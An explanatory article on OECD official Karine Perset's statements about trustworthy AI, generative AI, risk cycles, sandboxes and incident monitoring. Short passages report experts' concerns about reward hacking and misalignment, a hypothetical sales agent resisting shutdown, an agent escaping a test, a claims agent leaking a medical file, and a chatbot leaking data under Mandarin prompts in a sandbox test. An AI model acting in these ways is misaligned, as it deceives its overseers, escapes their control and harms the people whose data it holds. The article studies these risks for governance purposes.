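# Karine Perset's public statements on generative AI, trustworthy AI and risk governance

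## Perset's role and her case for common AI rules before 2023

Karine Perset is a Franco-American economist and Deputy Head of the AI and Emerging Digital Technologies Division at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries that gathers evidence and agrees policy standards. She oversees the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website where governments can compare national AI policies, data and practical tools. By the end of 2022, just before generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt) became a mass product, her main public argument was for what policy officials call interoperability, meaning that countries can have different AI laws provided their rules, standards and reports work together.

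Perset came to AI from internet policy. A speaker biography, RegHorizon's *Karine Perset*, lists an economics degree from the University of Westminster, two master's degrees from Université Paris Dauphine, and research on internet intermediaries and internet governance. She was counsellor to the OECD's directors for science, technology and industry, then adviser to the committee representing governments at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. An OECD speaker page from 2021 gives her title as economist and policy analyst, although she already ran the Observatory and its Network of Experts, an informal group from government, business, academia and civil society. She was head of the AI unit by February 2022, according to an OECD conference page, and another OECD page lists her in the same post in 2024. At a summit later that year, the OECD listed her as acting head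 of the whole division. She still held that title in April 2025, according to the biography on a Singapore conference site, SCAI's *Karine Perset* (2025). Her current profile, OECD's *Karine Perset*, gives her title as "Deputy Head".

### The OECD and its AI Principles

The OECD's governing Council can adopt binding Decisions, though it cannot legislate for members as a parliament can. On AI it chose a Recommendation, which has no legal force. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes such texts as a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to carry out. They are a form of soft law, a term for principles, guidelines and codes that governments or companies endorse but no court enforces directly. The Council also acts by unanimity, so it adopts only wording that no member was willing to veto. *The Legal Effects of the OECD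 Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2003) explains that a text does not apply to a member that abstains, but the abstention does not block it, so governments that disagree usually abstain.

More than 50 experts prepared the ground for the AI Recommendation in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted it that May, and the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from it in June. It contains ten principles. The first five are values, and "trustworthy AI" in OECD usage means AI that meets them:

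- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet.
- Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: the people who build and run AI should respect these throughout a system's life and keep humans able to oversee it.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI, and anyone it harms should get enough information to challenge the result.
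- Robustness, security and safety: a system should work properly under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and humans should be able to override, repair or retire it.
- Accountability: developers and operators should answer for their systems, keep records and manage risks at every phase.

Under the other five, governments should invest in AI research, foster the data and computing infrastructure AI needs, set policies that allow controlled testing, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally.

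These summaries follow the text as ministers revised it in 2024. In March 2022, *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI*, by Perset's director, Wyckoff (2022), gave the heading of the third recommendation to governments as "Providing an enabling policy environment for AI". Since 2024 the heading has called for an "interoperable governance and policy environment". Perset was publicly arguing for interoperability well before it was added to the heading, though nothing shows that she was responsible for the change.

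### Whose views are these?

Perset is a member of the OECD's secretariat, the permanent staff serving governments that disagree with one another. The OECD's *Code of Conduct* (2017) lists loyalty, impartiality and discretion among the general principles for officials, and has a section on their statements and publications. An official in that position has good reason to choose words that every member can accept, and her silence on a subject is weak evidence of what she thinks about it.

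Some sources on Perset's views are more reliable than others. Her interviews, transcripts and slides come closest to what she herself argues. Other people may have shaped the wording of the texts she signed. For example, Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote the OECD's paper on the terminology of AI incidents, which are roughly events in which AI leads to harm. An expert group discussed the paper at six meetings and the governments' working party discussed it at five, so a given phrase might be Perset's, her co-author's or a delegate's.

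Summaries by other people are harder to use. The IGF agenda *Realizing Trustworthy AI through Stakeholder Collaboration* (2022) shows that she was scheduled to give the OECD's presentation at a workshop on 29 November 2022. Digital Watch's published account of the session, *Realizing trustworthy AI through stakeholder collaboration* (2022), covers OECD ideas at length but attributes nothing to any speaker. OECD documents without her name on them establish the institution's position but are not statements by her, although she may well have overseen some of them.

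### From local and global effects to interoperable rules

Perset's earliest useful statement comes from an interview released on 4 July 2020 by Emerj (2020), which produces a podcast on AI in business. The accompanying article, *The Principles of AI Governance*, is mostly the interviewer's paraphrase, but it quotes her directly on scale. AI systems "that have local impact will require local governance", she said, and those with a global impact "will require global response". She compared AI to environmental policy and tax, where some problems stay within a country and others cross borders. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't settle cases in between, such as a hiring model that a company builds in one country and sells in thirty others.

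Some time before November 2021 she gave a fuller interview to the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute that studies technology and society. In *Policy experiments are important to provide controlled and transparent AI systems*, she said that "we should move slowly" on regulating AI, because strict rules can hold back innovations that make a technology safer, such as bias detection. She preferred experiments that governments could run, evaluate, and then expand or abandon. She also wanted controls to increase with risk. A voluntary ethical code might be enough for a low-risk system, while a high-risk one would need business standards with clear disclosure and compliance mechanisms. When asked for best practices, she named tools from Canada and Japan but said it was too early to call anything best practice.

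The following year, Perset (2022) argued in *Tracking AI incidents can help protect citizens from the risks of AI* that heavy regulation could be hard to enforce and could stifle innovation, while light control could let risks continue or get worse. She wrote that governments therefore needed facts about where AI was already causing harm, such as discrimination, voter manipulation and fatal crashes of autonomous vehicles, but were struggling to agree even on what counts as an incident. Since AI crosses borders, she wanted a shared evidence base and interoperable national policies.

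Perset explained interoperability most clearly at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion meeting, the week before her Lisbon talk. It "doesn't mean having the same rules", she said, according to the captioned transcript from the IGF (2022). Countries would draw their red lines in different places but could still align their terminology, ideally before risk-assessment standards took effect, because governments that use the same word for different things will find it very hard to make their systems work together later.

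At the same session, Sally Radwan, who coordinated the African Union's working group on AI, thought a single binding global agreement was unrealistic. She proposed regional agreements with bridges between them, which fitted well with Perset's position. A Brazilian speaker disagreed with Radwan's scepticism, citing the international climate regime as proof that governments can be more ambitious. Jamila Venturini, who directs the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, raised a harder problem for Perset. She said many risky systems in Latin America's public sector are not fully automated and do not use machine learning, so a strict shared concept of AI could leave the people they affect unprotected. A common vocabulary helps governments talk to each other, but Venturini doubted that Latin American and African countries had much say in what it covers. Perset did not really answer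 these concerns in her remarks at the session.

### The Lisbon talk and its risk cycle

On 6 December 2022, Perset spoke at a roundtable on AI and skills at the invitation of the Lisbon Council, a think tank. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members steering the European Union's AI Act through the European Parliament, was also invited. According to the event page, the discussion fed directly into negotiations on the Act.

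In the opening slide of *OECD & Trustworthy AI*, Perset (2022) called it urgent to make AI safeguards interoperable internationally. She wrote that "over- and under-regulation would be problematic" and that the window for finding the right balance was "now". The slides are mostly headings, so the reasoning has to come from her article and her remarks at the Forum. The urgency was about making rules compatible, so it did not reverse the earlier call to "move slowly". With a binding European law already in negotiation, countries that waited too long would have to reconcile frameworks they had already written.

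The slides then set out a four-step cycle for managing AI risks: define, assess, treat and govern. The cycle was institutional work rather than Perset's own theory. Wyckoff had presented a five-step version in March (define, assess, mitigate, monitor, assure). The slides barely explain their steps, but the OECD's unsigned page *Advancing accountability in AI* explains them.

Perset used a credit scorer to explain what an AI system is. It takes in data about an applicant, the applicant's past loans and similar people, applies a statistical model, and produces a score and a recommendation. The bank then grants or refuses the loan, with varying involvement from human bankers. She did not take the example through the cycle, so most of the walk-through below is an illustration with invented numbers.

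The *define* step establishes the system's context: what it does, whom it affects and which principles are at stake. The OECD had already done this for credit scoring in *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), which classified it as a system that bank employees use, that applicants cannot opt out of, and that affects human rights. It often relies on personally identifiable data, it can change during operation, and a human supervises it. An earlier OECD blog post explains that this step comes first because essentially the same technology can recommend films or decide on mortgages, and mistakes matter far more with mortgages.

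To *assess* is to estimate how likely and how serious the harms are, for individuals and in aggregate. Suppose 100,000 people who would repay a loan apply in a year, 10,000 of them from one poor district. The model wrongly refuses 2% of the applicants from elsewhere (1,800 people) and 6% of those from the district (600 people). Applicants from the district are three times as likely to be wrongly refused, but none of them can see this from their own refusal. It shows only in the totals. If every bank in town buys the same model, those 600 people may be unable to get a loan from any of them.

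To *treat* a risk is to stop, prevent or reduce the harm in proportion to its size. The bank might remove the postcode from the data and retrain the model, or send refusals from the district to a human banker. If neither worked, it could withdraw the system. To *govern* is to keep the process going by monitoring results, documenting decisions and consulting the people affected. Because this model can change in use, last year's assessment may no longer hold, and the bank would have to repeat the cycle.

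The cycle suits a lender because a lender's system has a single use. In its launch slides of February 2022, the OECD also tried to classify GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, and warned that nearly every answer depended on how the model was used. People who had tested the framework gave more consistent answers when the application was more specific. So the first step, on which the other three depend, was already difficult for general-purpose models. Perset's Lisbon slides don't mention this problem. They also don't use the term "generative AI", though OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier.

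Perset was optimistic about enforcement in the talk. She proposed extending the OECD's guidelines on responsible business conduct to AI, since 50 countries already used them and they included a way to resolve disputes. On a slide, she promised "high returns for minimal effort", without evidence that the returns would be high or the effort minimal. She was more tentative about incident reporting, asking who should report, to whom, and whether reporting should be voluntary or mandatory.

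### What experts had told the OECD in October

On 20 October 2022, seven weeks before Lisbon, Perset's AI unit and the OECD's foresight unit held a closed workshop with eleven outside experts, including Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jade Leung of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Perset and Duncan Cass-Beggs, who led the foresight unit, opened it by outlining the OECD's work on future AI risks. The summary, OECD (2022), attributes the views that follow to participants as a group, and none of them to Perset.

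The experts expected an important milestone when developers combined large foundation models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for desirable actions, and let the resulting agents act in the world, for instance over the internet. These agents could do useful work, but they could also be misaligned, producing results their users did not intend. The experts said no robust method existed for keeping a system's outputs in line with its user's goals or broader human values. They pointed to reward hacking as a small version of the problem that researchers could already observe. In reward hacking, a system exploits a flaw in how its designers specified the reward, scoring well without doing what they wanted.

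Participants agreed that future AI could pose critical, potentially existential risks, and that governments should pay attention before those risks grew. They also worried about cyberweapons, mass persuasion, job losses among well-paid workers such as programmers, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Their agreement is limited evidence of wider expert opinion, because the OECD had picked a small group focused on long-term risks, and a note to the summary describes the meeting as an initial scoping discussion.

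Still, Perset had heard the case for taking misalignment seriously before ChatGPT was released. Her Lisbon slides included little of it. They mention an expert group on AI foresight and a project on long-term developments, but not reward hacking or existential risk. The slides define an AI system as working towards objectives "generally aligned with human preferences", though the October experts had said that nobody yet knew how to guarantee something close to this.

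## 2023: what she said and signed about generative AI

Most of Perset's public work in 2023 was about generative AI, prompted mainly by a request from the G7. In April the G7's digital ministers agreed to take stock of the technology. In May G7 leaders met in Hiroshima, where they set up a series of international talks on generative AI, called the Hiroshima AI Process, and asked the OECD to contribute. The OECD sent G7 members a questionnaire and published the results under its own name in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). It also produced a paper co-authored by Perset, which an unsigned OECD page describes as a report to inform G7 ministers.

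### The Telecom Paris talk

On 5 June 2023 Perset gave a webinar for Télécom Paris, a French engineering school. In *Generative AI and language models* (2023), she described generative AI as a form of AI that produces new content. In her account, a model learns from massive amounts of data, receives an input, and predicts the next word or pixel, producing something new that resembles the data it learned from. This is a fair description of a chatbot but a less accurate one of image generators like Midjourney, which she also showed, because most of them start from random noise and clean up the whole picture over many steps.

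She separated generative AI from other AI by its output. Her slide put artificial faces and synthetic voices on the generative side, and cancer diagnosis tools, anomaly detection, self-driving systems, and the recognition of faces, voices or objects on the other. The distinction applies even if engineers trained a face generator and a face recognition system on the same photographs. General-purpose chatbots blur it. If a bank asks one whether to lend to an applicant, the output is both new text and a recommendation. The OECD's updated definition of an AI system, adopted that November, allows for both because it lists content as an output alongside predictions, recommendations and decisions (Sheehan and Perset, 2024, *AI Governance and the Role of the OECD*).

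Perset then sorted the problems of generative AI under the OECD AI Principles. She placed environmental effects and the availability of language technology under benefit to people and planet, and bias, privacy and disinformation under human rights and fairness. She listed the specifications of "black-box" language models under transparency and, under safety, called the technology a "double-edged sword". Under accountability she only asked, "Who should be held accountable and how?", and she repeated the question under international cooperation. She placed copyright and jobs under the recommendations to governments.

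The slides are mostly short headings, but an OECD blog post from that spring, *As language models and generative AI take the world by storm*, helps explain the harder ones. Even the developers of large language models don't understand how a model reaches a particular output, so its behaviour is difficult to predict or constrain. It can also be costly to work out who supplied the data, who trained the model and who adapted it. For example, a housing association whose chatbot gives discriminatory advice may have bought it from a firm that built it on another company's model, and none of the three may know which part of the training caused the problem.

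Perset treated generative AI as a new case for principles that governments had agreed in 2019. This suits an organisation that works by consensus, because nobody has to negotiate a new list. But it places every problem under a principle without showing which problems are most serious, and the slides have no entry for loss of human control. The closest item covers the OECD's own work, which includes foresight on "networked AI systems".

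### Two incidents, neither of them generative

To show why the OECD was developing a global monitor of AI incidents, Perset used two cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. In one, from 2021, a traffic camera in Bath photographed a woman walking along the road in a T-shirt with the word KNITTER on it. Her bag strap apparently altered the word enough for the software to read it as KN19TER, the number plate of a car belonging to David Knight, who lived 120 miles away in Surrey. Knight received a £90 fine for driving in a bus lane, which the local authority agreed to cancel, according to PetaPixel's *Traffic Camera Mistakes Woman for Car, Issues Ticket to Car Owner* (2021). Perset described the case correctly, but the database's own entry, *Incident 171*, wrongly treats the pedestrian and the person fined as the same Bath resident.

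Her other case was from the Chinese city of Ningbo in 2018. A camera at a crossing detected the face of Dong Mingzhu, who chaired the air conditioner maker Gree, in an advert on a passing bus, and the system displayed her on a public screen for jaywalkers. The police deleted the picture and promised to upgrade the system, as Li reported in *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*. Perset's slide adds that the woman's credit score dropped, but neither Li nor Engadget's *Chinese facial recognition confuses bus ad with jaywalker* (2018) mentions this. The claim is doubtful, given how quickly the police admitted the mistake.

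Neither incident involved generative AI. Both were recognition errors, which Perset's slide classed as non-generative, so they are poor evidence about the subject of the talk, though better evidence for keeping records. In both cases the system penalised someone who wasn't there, an error that anyone who looked at the photograph would have seen at once.

The harm in these examples was also mild, and similar errors have since caused much more serious harm. In February 2026 a camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread an SUV's license plate, and police officers held an innocent couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back. The case comes from *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026), by the Institute for Justice, a legal group that campaigns on the issue. The OECD's monitor, which was operating by then, has an entry on wrongful police stops in Colorado,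 *Automated License Plate Readers Cause Wrongful Stops and Privacy Harms* (2026).

### Four routes for policy

Near the end of the talk Perset compared four ways in which governments were responding to generative AI. She called them "paths being explored".

| Route | Her examples |
| --- | --- |
| Soft law and self-regulation | Technical tools, codes of conduct and model cards in the US, EU, UK and Japan |
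| Standards and risk frameworks | In the US: public assessments of models against the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST, and a call for comments on AI accountability |
| Existing rules and regulators | In the UK: the regulators for health and safety, human rights and competition. In the EU: a task force on ChatGPT set up by the European Data Protection Board |
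| AI-specific law | The EU's AI Act in the European Parliament's version, and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act |

The routes differ mainly in what happens to a company that does not cooperate. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on thousands of copyrighted novels and on people's private messages. Under soft law, it might publish a model card, a short document on what a model is for, how developers trained it and where it fails. If the card leaves out the novels, the developer risks little more than embarrassment. Under a risk framework, the developer would have to do more, by identifying the problem, measuring it and deciding what to do about it. But NIST's framework is voluntary, so this works best when a large customer insists on it.

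Existing law carries penalties. A data protection authority could act immediately on the private messages, but not on the novels, because copyright is outside its remit. The Parliament's version of the AI Act would have required the developer to publish a summary of its copyrighted training data. That would have addressed the novels, but only after years of negotiation. The EU adopted its Act in 2024, while Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025.

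Perset did not rank the four routes, and a government can use several at once. The EU, for example, appears under three of them. Her slides describe only one approach as an OECD focus, "smart regulation via regulatory experimentation". This includes regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision. She had told the Rathenau Instituut much the same before November 2021, so ChatGPT does not seem to have changed her mind about how governments should learn to regulate.

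### The September paper

On 18 September 2023 the OECD published *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence*, by Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill, as the first of its Artificial Intelligence Papers. In the abstract they named labour market shifts, copyright uncertainty, perpetuated bias, and the use of AI for disinformation and manipulated content. They warned that the consequences could extend to distorted markets and incitement to violence. An unsigned OECD web summary with the same title (2023) covers the issues in more detail, though its wording may not be that of Perset and her co-authors.

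The OECD wrote in the summary that generative AI was not yet an entirely reliable or trustworthy source of information, even though millions of people used it daily. Models can repeat prejudices in their training data. The OECD also wrote that discrimination is made worse by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of what the raters liked. The summary doesn't explain how, but one possible mechanism is that if most raters share a prejudice, the training rewards answers that fit it. Developers also use this method to make models less offensive, so it can either increase or reduce discrimination. Another unsigned OECD page describes a feedback loop in which poor synthetic content spreads online and developers then train later models on it.

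One copyright problem was whether developers could train models on protected works without permission, and whether the law should make an exception for them. The World Intellectual Property Organization had asked this in 2020, and the OECD left it open. In June 2025 a US federal judge, William Alsup, ruled in a case against Anthropic that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. This is one American ruling and doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

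The other problem was who owns what a model produces. The summary reports that most jurisdictions agreed nobody could copyright a work that AI had generated autonomously, but it suggests that rights could go to someone else, such as the system's programmer. The programmer is an odd candidate, because with an image generator, for example, the user at least wrote the prompt, while the programmer has never seen the picture.

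The summary's labour market figure needs qualification. The OECD's Employment Outlook of July 2023 estimated that occupations at the highest risk of automation accounted for about 27% of employment. When it came out, the OECD warned that its members "may be on the cusp of an AI revolution", as quoted in The Irish Times' *OECD says rich economies on cusp of AI revolution* (2023). But the 27% covers automation technologies in general, including AI, and rests on experts' judgements from before ChatGPT. It is the share of people working in exposed occupations, not a forecast that 27% of jobs will disappear. The estimate would probably be higher if the OECD asked experts the same questions today, because AI can now do many more of the tasks involved.

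Employers may also respond to exposure in different ways. The summary predicts some new tasks and jobs, and recommends retraining and protection for workers' rights. In a later text on the OECD's work, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, stressed that whether AI creates or destroys jobs depends on companies' decisions, talks with workers and retraining as well as on the technology.

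The summary also cites a projection that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. It names no source, but the number matches one that Goldman Sachs published in April 2023. It is too early to check the projection. Judging by investment, the claim that generative AI was developing rapidly has held up well. The OECD reported in 2026 that venture capital for generative AI firms rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023 and $35.3 billion in 2025.

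### Power-seeking and "collective disempowerment"

The paper's most speculative subject is what happens as AI systems act more independently. In AI safety research, power-seeking means acquiring resources or influence because they help with almost any goal. For example, an AI agent trying to increase a shop's sales might resist being switched off because it couldn't sell anything while off.

In the summary, the OECD treated it as an open question whether models have these tendencies. It attributed the concern to "recent AI safety research" and called it "fiercely debated". It was much less cautious about what would happen if systems became more agentic. It thought the consequences would likely include systemic, delayed harms and "collective disempowerment", a slow erosion of people's power to make decisions.

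The summary gives no source for these terms, but very similar ones appear in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, February 2023), which treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when it can pursue a goal without being told how, acts without a human in between, behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective, and plans over long periods. The paper compares a search engine, whose user chooses and reads the papers for a literature review, with a system that takes only the topic and does the rest. The second system saves its user a lot of time, but the user no longer decides which papers matter.

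If a whole society delegated decisions this way, people could be disempowered without any AI system seeking power. A city might let software allocate housing, school places and benefits, and find after ten years that nobody on its staff can make those decisions or tell whether the software makes them well. Chan and colleagues also insisted that calling a system agentic does not make the people who build it any less responsible.

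The summary describes two routes to disempowerment, and only one depends on the disputed research on power-seeking. The other starts with familiar problems, including job losses, unreliable information, surveillance and censorship, which could "mature into systemic harms" if governments ignored them. The OECD's unsigned page on risks is more guarded. It says power-seeking and hidden sub-goals could lead to these harms "if manifested", and leaves them to the organisation's work on AI futures.

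Researchers were still arguing about power-seeking two years later. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cites both *Optimal policies tend to seek power* and *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

The OECD was rather vague about what it wanted governments to do about all this. The summary calls for "critical policy action" on known challenges before they become widespread. That is sensible advice about bias or disinformation, but hidden sub-goals are not a known challenge in the same sense, and fixing copyright law would not address them. The summary does not propose testing models for power-seeking or restricting those that show it, although experts at the OECD's October 2022 workshop had said that no robust method of alignment existed. The OECD's later report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, included more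 specific ideas, such as "red lines" for AI.

### The roundtable of 31 May

Some of the experts advising the OECD had already been much more specific. On 31 May 2023, five days before the Telecom Paris talk, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory and the OECD's foresight unit held an online meeting of a new expert group on AI futures. Its co-chairs were Francesca Rossi of IBM, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Michael Schönstein of the German government. Fourteen other experts took part, from organisations including Meta, the Alan Turing Institute and the digital rights group Access Now. The OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* summarises their views without attributing any of them. Perset ran the Observatory but is not listed as a participant.

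The clearest disagreement is in the written contributions. One view was that governments should avoid "large, bulky regulatory regimes", especially horizontal laws, which cover AI across every sector and could stifle innovation. Vertical rules for particular uses, such as medicine or credit, would be more precise. According to the summary, though, this approach is piecemeal, because regulators have to write new rules whenever a new kind of application appears.

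The opposing view was that some general-purpose models might have dangerous capabilities that their developers never intended. Its supporters wanted regulators to be able to require developers to evaluate models for "dangerous capabilities and alignment" and companies to file risk evaluations. They thought voluntary compliance was not enough because the potential harm was too great to trust developers to do this properly on their own.

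The right approach depends on whether the danger comes from the model itself or from how people use it. If a model can help a stranger write malware, rules for hospitals and banks won't prevent that, and the case for testing the model before release is strong. If most harm comes from careless use in particular settings, sector rules will prevent more of it at a lower cost.

The two positions are closer than they first look, though. The contribution that warned against AI "panic" also accepted that regulators could require longer testing or sandboxes for riskier applications. In the discussion, participants wanted independent experts to design the tests and said the main obstacle to regulation was a lack of effective enforcement. Some thought fines were too small to deter large companies and suggested forcing these companies to delete models built on flawed data.

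Perset did not take a side between these positions in her talk. She listed binding law next to voluntary codes and did not mention mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities. Her interest in regulatory experiments is closer to the view of the participants who wanted flexibility, while the urgency of the September summary is closer to the view of those who wanted compulsory evaluations. But the summary doesn't recommend voluntary or binding rules over the other either. Her position in Lisbon, that too much regulation and too little would both cause problems, is compatible with both views. The G7 audience was probably also a reason for this reticence. France, Germany and Italy were negotiating a binding law through the EU, while the United States and Japan relied mostly on voluntary measures and the United Kingdom on its existing regulators, so a paper meant for all seven governments could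 hardly have criticized the approach some of them had chosen.

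## 2026: accountability for more autonomous systems

On 27 August 2026 TIME named Perset one of the 100 most influential people in AI. Its profile, Khalid's *Karine Perset* (2026), reports that she sees accountability, one of the OECD AI Principles, as increasingly important as models grow more powerful. Perset said accountability covers not only whether a system works but also "whether it respects everything the other principles set out". She added: "The more capable and autonomous these systems become, the more rests on that." The profile also mentions the industry's "risks to humanity", which is Khalid's phrase.

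Her reading of the principle matches the 2019 text, which already made the people who build and run AI accountable for its proper functioning and for respecting the other principles. She placed more emphasis on that accountability and gave the systems' autonomy as the reason.

She also said that most of her job is getting 46 governments "to understand the same thing the same way". The OECD has 38 members, so the figure probably includes other countries that take part in its AI work. She conceded that the OECD's definitions "aren't perfect" but, in Khalid's paraphrase, said they are the only ones that exist. The EU's AI Act has its own definition of a serious incident, so the claim is too strong if it covers all definitions, but it is more plausible for definitions shared by governments on several continents. Without shared definitions, one country might record an agent's escape from a test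 as a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) while another recorded nothing until someone got hurt, and nobody could compare their totals.

### What accountability would ask of companies

Suppose an insurer buys an AI agent to settle car insurance claims. The agent pays in a day instead of three weeks and rarely gets a sum wrong. But it offers less money to people who write poor English, doesn't tell claimants they are dealing with software, and once sent a claimant's medical file to a repair garage. On Perset's reading, someone has to answer for these failures of fairness, transparency and privacy, even though the agent did the job the insurer bought it for.

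The developer would have to test for such failures before selling the agent, warn the insurer about any it couldn't fix, and build in logs, access limits and a way to stop the agent mid-task. The insurer would have to decide which files and payment systems the agent needs, compare settlements across groups of claimants, and let people appeal to a human. Responsibility for the medical file is the hardest to divide, because the developer built an agent that would send it and the insurer gave that agent access to it.

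Autonomy makes accountability harder. When a claims handler approves each payment, investigators can ask the handler why they approved it. If an agent takes two hundred steps by itself, no person decided on any of them, and responsibility has to rest with the people who built it and switched it on.

In these remarks, Perset doesn't specify how strict this responsibility should be. A developer could be liable for every breach, which would compensate victims but might keep useful products off the market, since developers can't fully control what their models do. Or it could be liable only when it failed to take reasonable care, but then someone harmed in a way nobody foresaw may get no compensation. The OECD's principle is closer to the second option, because it ties accountability to each company's role, the context and the state of the art.

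She also didn't say who should check compliance or what should happen to a company that doesn't comply. The Principles have no legal force, so penalties have to come from national law. In Lisbon she had suggested using the OECD's guidelines on responsible business conduct, which let people complain to national offices that mediate but cannot fine anyone. By February 2026 the OECD had published due diligence guidance for AI. According to the OECD's blog listing, Rashad Abelson and Barbara Bijelic, not Perset, wrote the post about that guidance.

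Deployers also need a way to check what developers tell them. Perset moderated a panel on open-source testing tools at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 17 February, with speakers from Mozilla, Mistral AI, OpenUK, the UK AI Security Institute and IIT Madras. According to the OECD's account of the session, many existing tools are proprietary or need expert users, and open-source ones could do for AI what free antivirus software did for early personal computers. The account doesn't attribute any of these views to Perset. The comparison somewhat overstates what the tools can do, because antivirus software mostly looked for known viruses, whereas an agent can fail in situations no tester thought of.

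The OECD's listing also credits Audrey Plonk, Sara Rendtorff-Smith and Perset with an 18 February post on the summit. The post appears to be *Turning AI ambition into action*, which is mostly a programme of events. It mentions increasingly autonomous agents as a sign that companies are putting AI to work, but doesn't discuss their risks. An event announcement is weak evidence of Perset's priorities, but she links autonomy to accountability much more clearly in her August remarks.

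### Regulatory sandboxes

The most detailed text Perset signed in 2026 is *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, which the OECD published on 18 March. The OECD's listing and the Living Library, a website that collects articles on governance, both credit it to Perset and Anna Pietikäinen. It is based on an OECD webinar the two moderated in November 2025, where speakers from seven countries compared their sandbox schemes. Perset had also led the drafting of the OECD's 2023 paper on AI sandboxes, with Muñoz Ferrandis and Yokomori.

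In a sandbox test, the regulator usually gives the firm temporary flexibility or a waiver from particular rules. The firm can test a product whose legal status is unclear, and may reach the market sooner. The regulator can see how the product fails while few people are exposed to it, and can correct the rules before they apply to everyone. Perset and Pietikäinen thought sandboxes are less useful when the risks are low or the rules are well established.

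Their best example comes from a pilot in Singapore, where 17 organisations from nine countries worked with 16 specialist testing firms. One chatbot handled English questions safely but leaked confidential information when prompted in Mandarin. The company could fix the leak, and regulators learned that testing in one language isn't enough. In December 2025, Spain used lessons from its own pilot to publish guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act.

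Perset and Pietikäinen were frank about what can go wrong:

- Regulators may lack the technical staff to supervise a complex system, and AI often falls under several of them. Luxembourg's scheme brings together 11 authorities and innovation bodies.
- Firms may shop around for the country with the loosest terms, which is why the post calls for sandboxes that work together across borders.
- Strict safeguards can put off small firms, as Korea found, while waivers make it harder to decide how much transparency and human oversight to insist on.
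- A waiver for one firm can be unfair to its competitors, and constitutional rules on equal treatment may limit it.
- The results may change nothing. Even Korea, which has long experience of such experiments, has found it difficult to turn them into better rules.

The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe* adds that most sandboxes address narrow problems and would need significant changes before large-scale use.

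Another problem is that a trial small enough to be safe may be too small to find rare failures, which matter a lot once a product has millions of users. If a mortgage chatbot gives disastrous advice to one customer in 10,000, a trial with 500 customers has only about a 5% chance of revealing the fault.

Limits on a trial's length and size protect the public when a product affects only its own customers. They protect people much less when an agent can send emails, move money or write to other people's servers, because it could harm people who never joined the trial. Perset and Pietikäinen raised a related issue in their list of open questions, asking how public institutions could acquire the expertise to supervise sandboxes for frontier-level AI, but they didn't propose an answer.

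### Incidents in the news

Companies can be held accountable for harm only if someone notices it. The OECD's incidents monitor looks for harm in news coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Ten articles about one deepfake should therefore count once. The monitor then looks for incidents and hazards among the events that involve AI.

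The monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. By late February 2026, the monitor's page showed about 13,664 incidents and hazards. According to the page, incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seemed to be getting more attention.

In February 2026 the OECD published *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a working paper whose OECD page doesn't name Perset. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. As a share of coverage, some themes are rising, some come and go, and some are declining.

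A problem can grow while its share of reports falls. If reports of privacy breaches rose from 40 out of 200 in one month to 60 out of 400 in another, their share would drop from 20% to 15% even though their number had risen by 50%. A government that moved staff away from privacy because of the lower percentage would be making a mistake.

The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents. The incidents it misses are unlikely to be random, because newspapers favor strange stories and famous victims. The wrongly refused loan applicants in the earlier example would never appear, since none of them could see the bias. An agent's misbehavior inside a company wouldn't appear either, unless the company disclosed it or someone leaked it. For autonomous systems, press reports therefore can't replace reports from the companies.

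### What companies report about their agents

The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework collects some of these. Organisations use the voluntary scheme, launched in February 2025, to describe how their practices compare with the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. An early OECD report covered 20 organisations. The OECD has since issued a second version of the framework, with questions specifically about agents.

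Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi published early findings from it on 1 December 2026 in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Perset did not sign the post. Of the 31 organisations reporting, 26 build or deploy agents. Their use ranges from a few agents for their own research to agentic features in thousands of product releases.

| What the 26 organisations with agents report | Number |
| --- | --- |
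| Specific practices to identify risks from agentic capabilities | 20 (77%) |
| How they address agents when managing risk over a system's life | 16 (62%) |
| Risk assessments of the whole system as well as the model | 8 (31%) |

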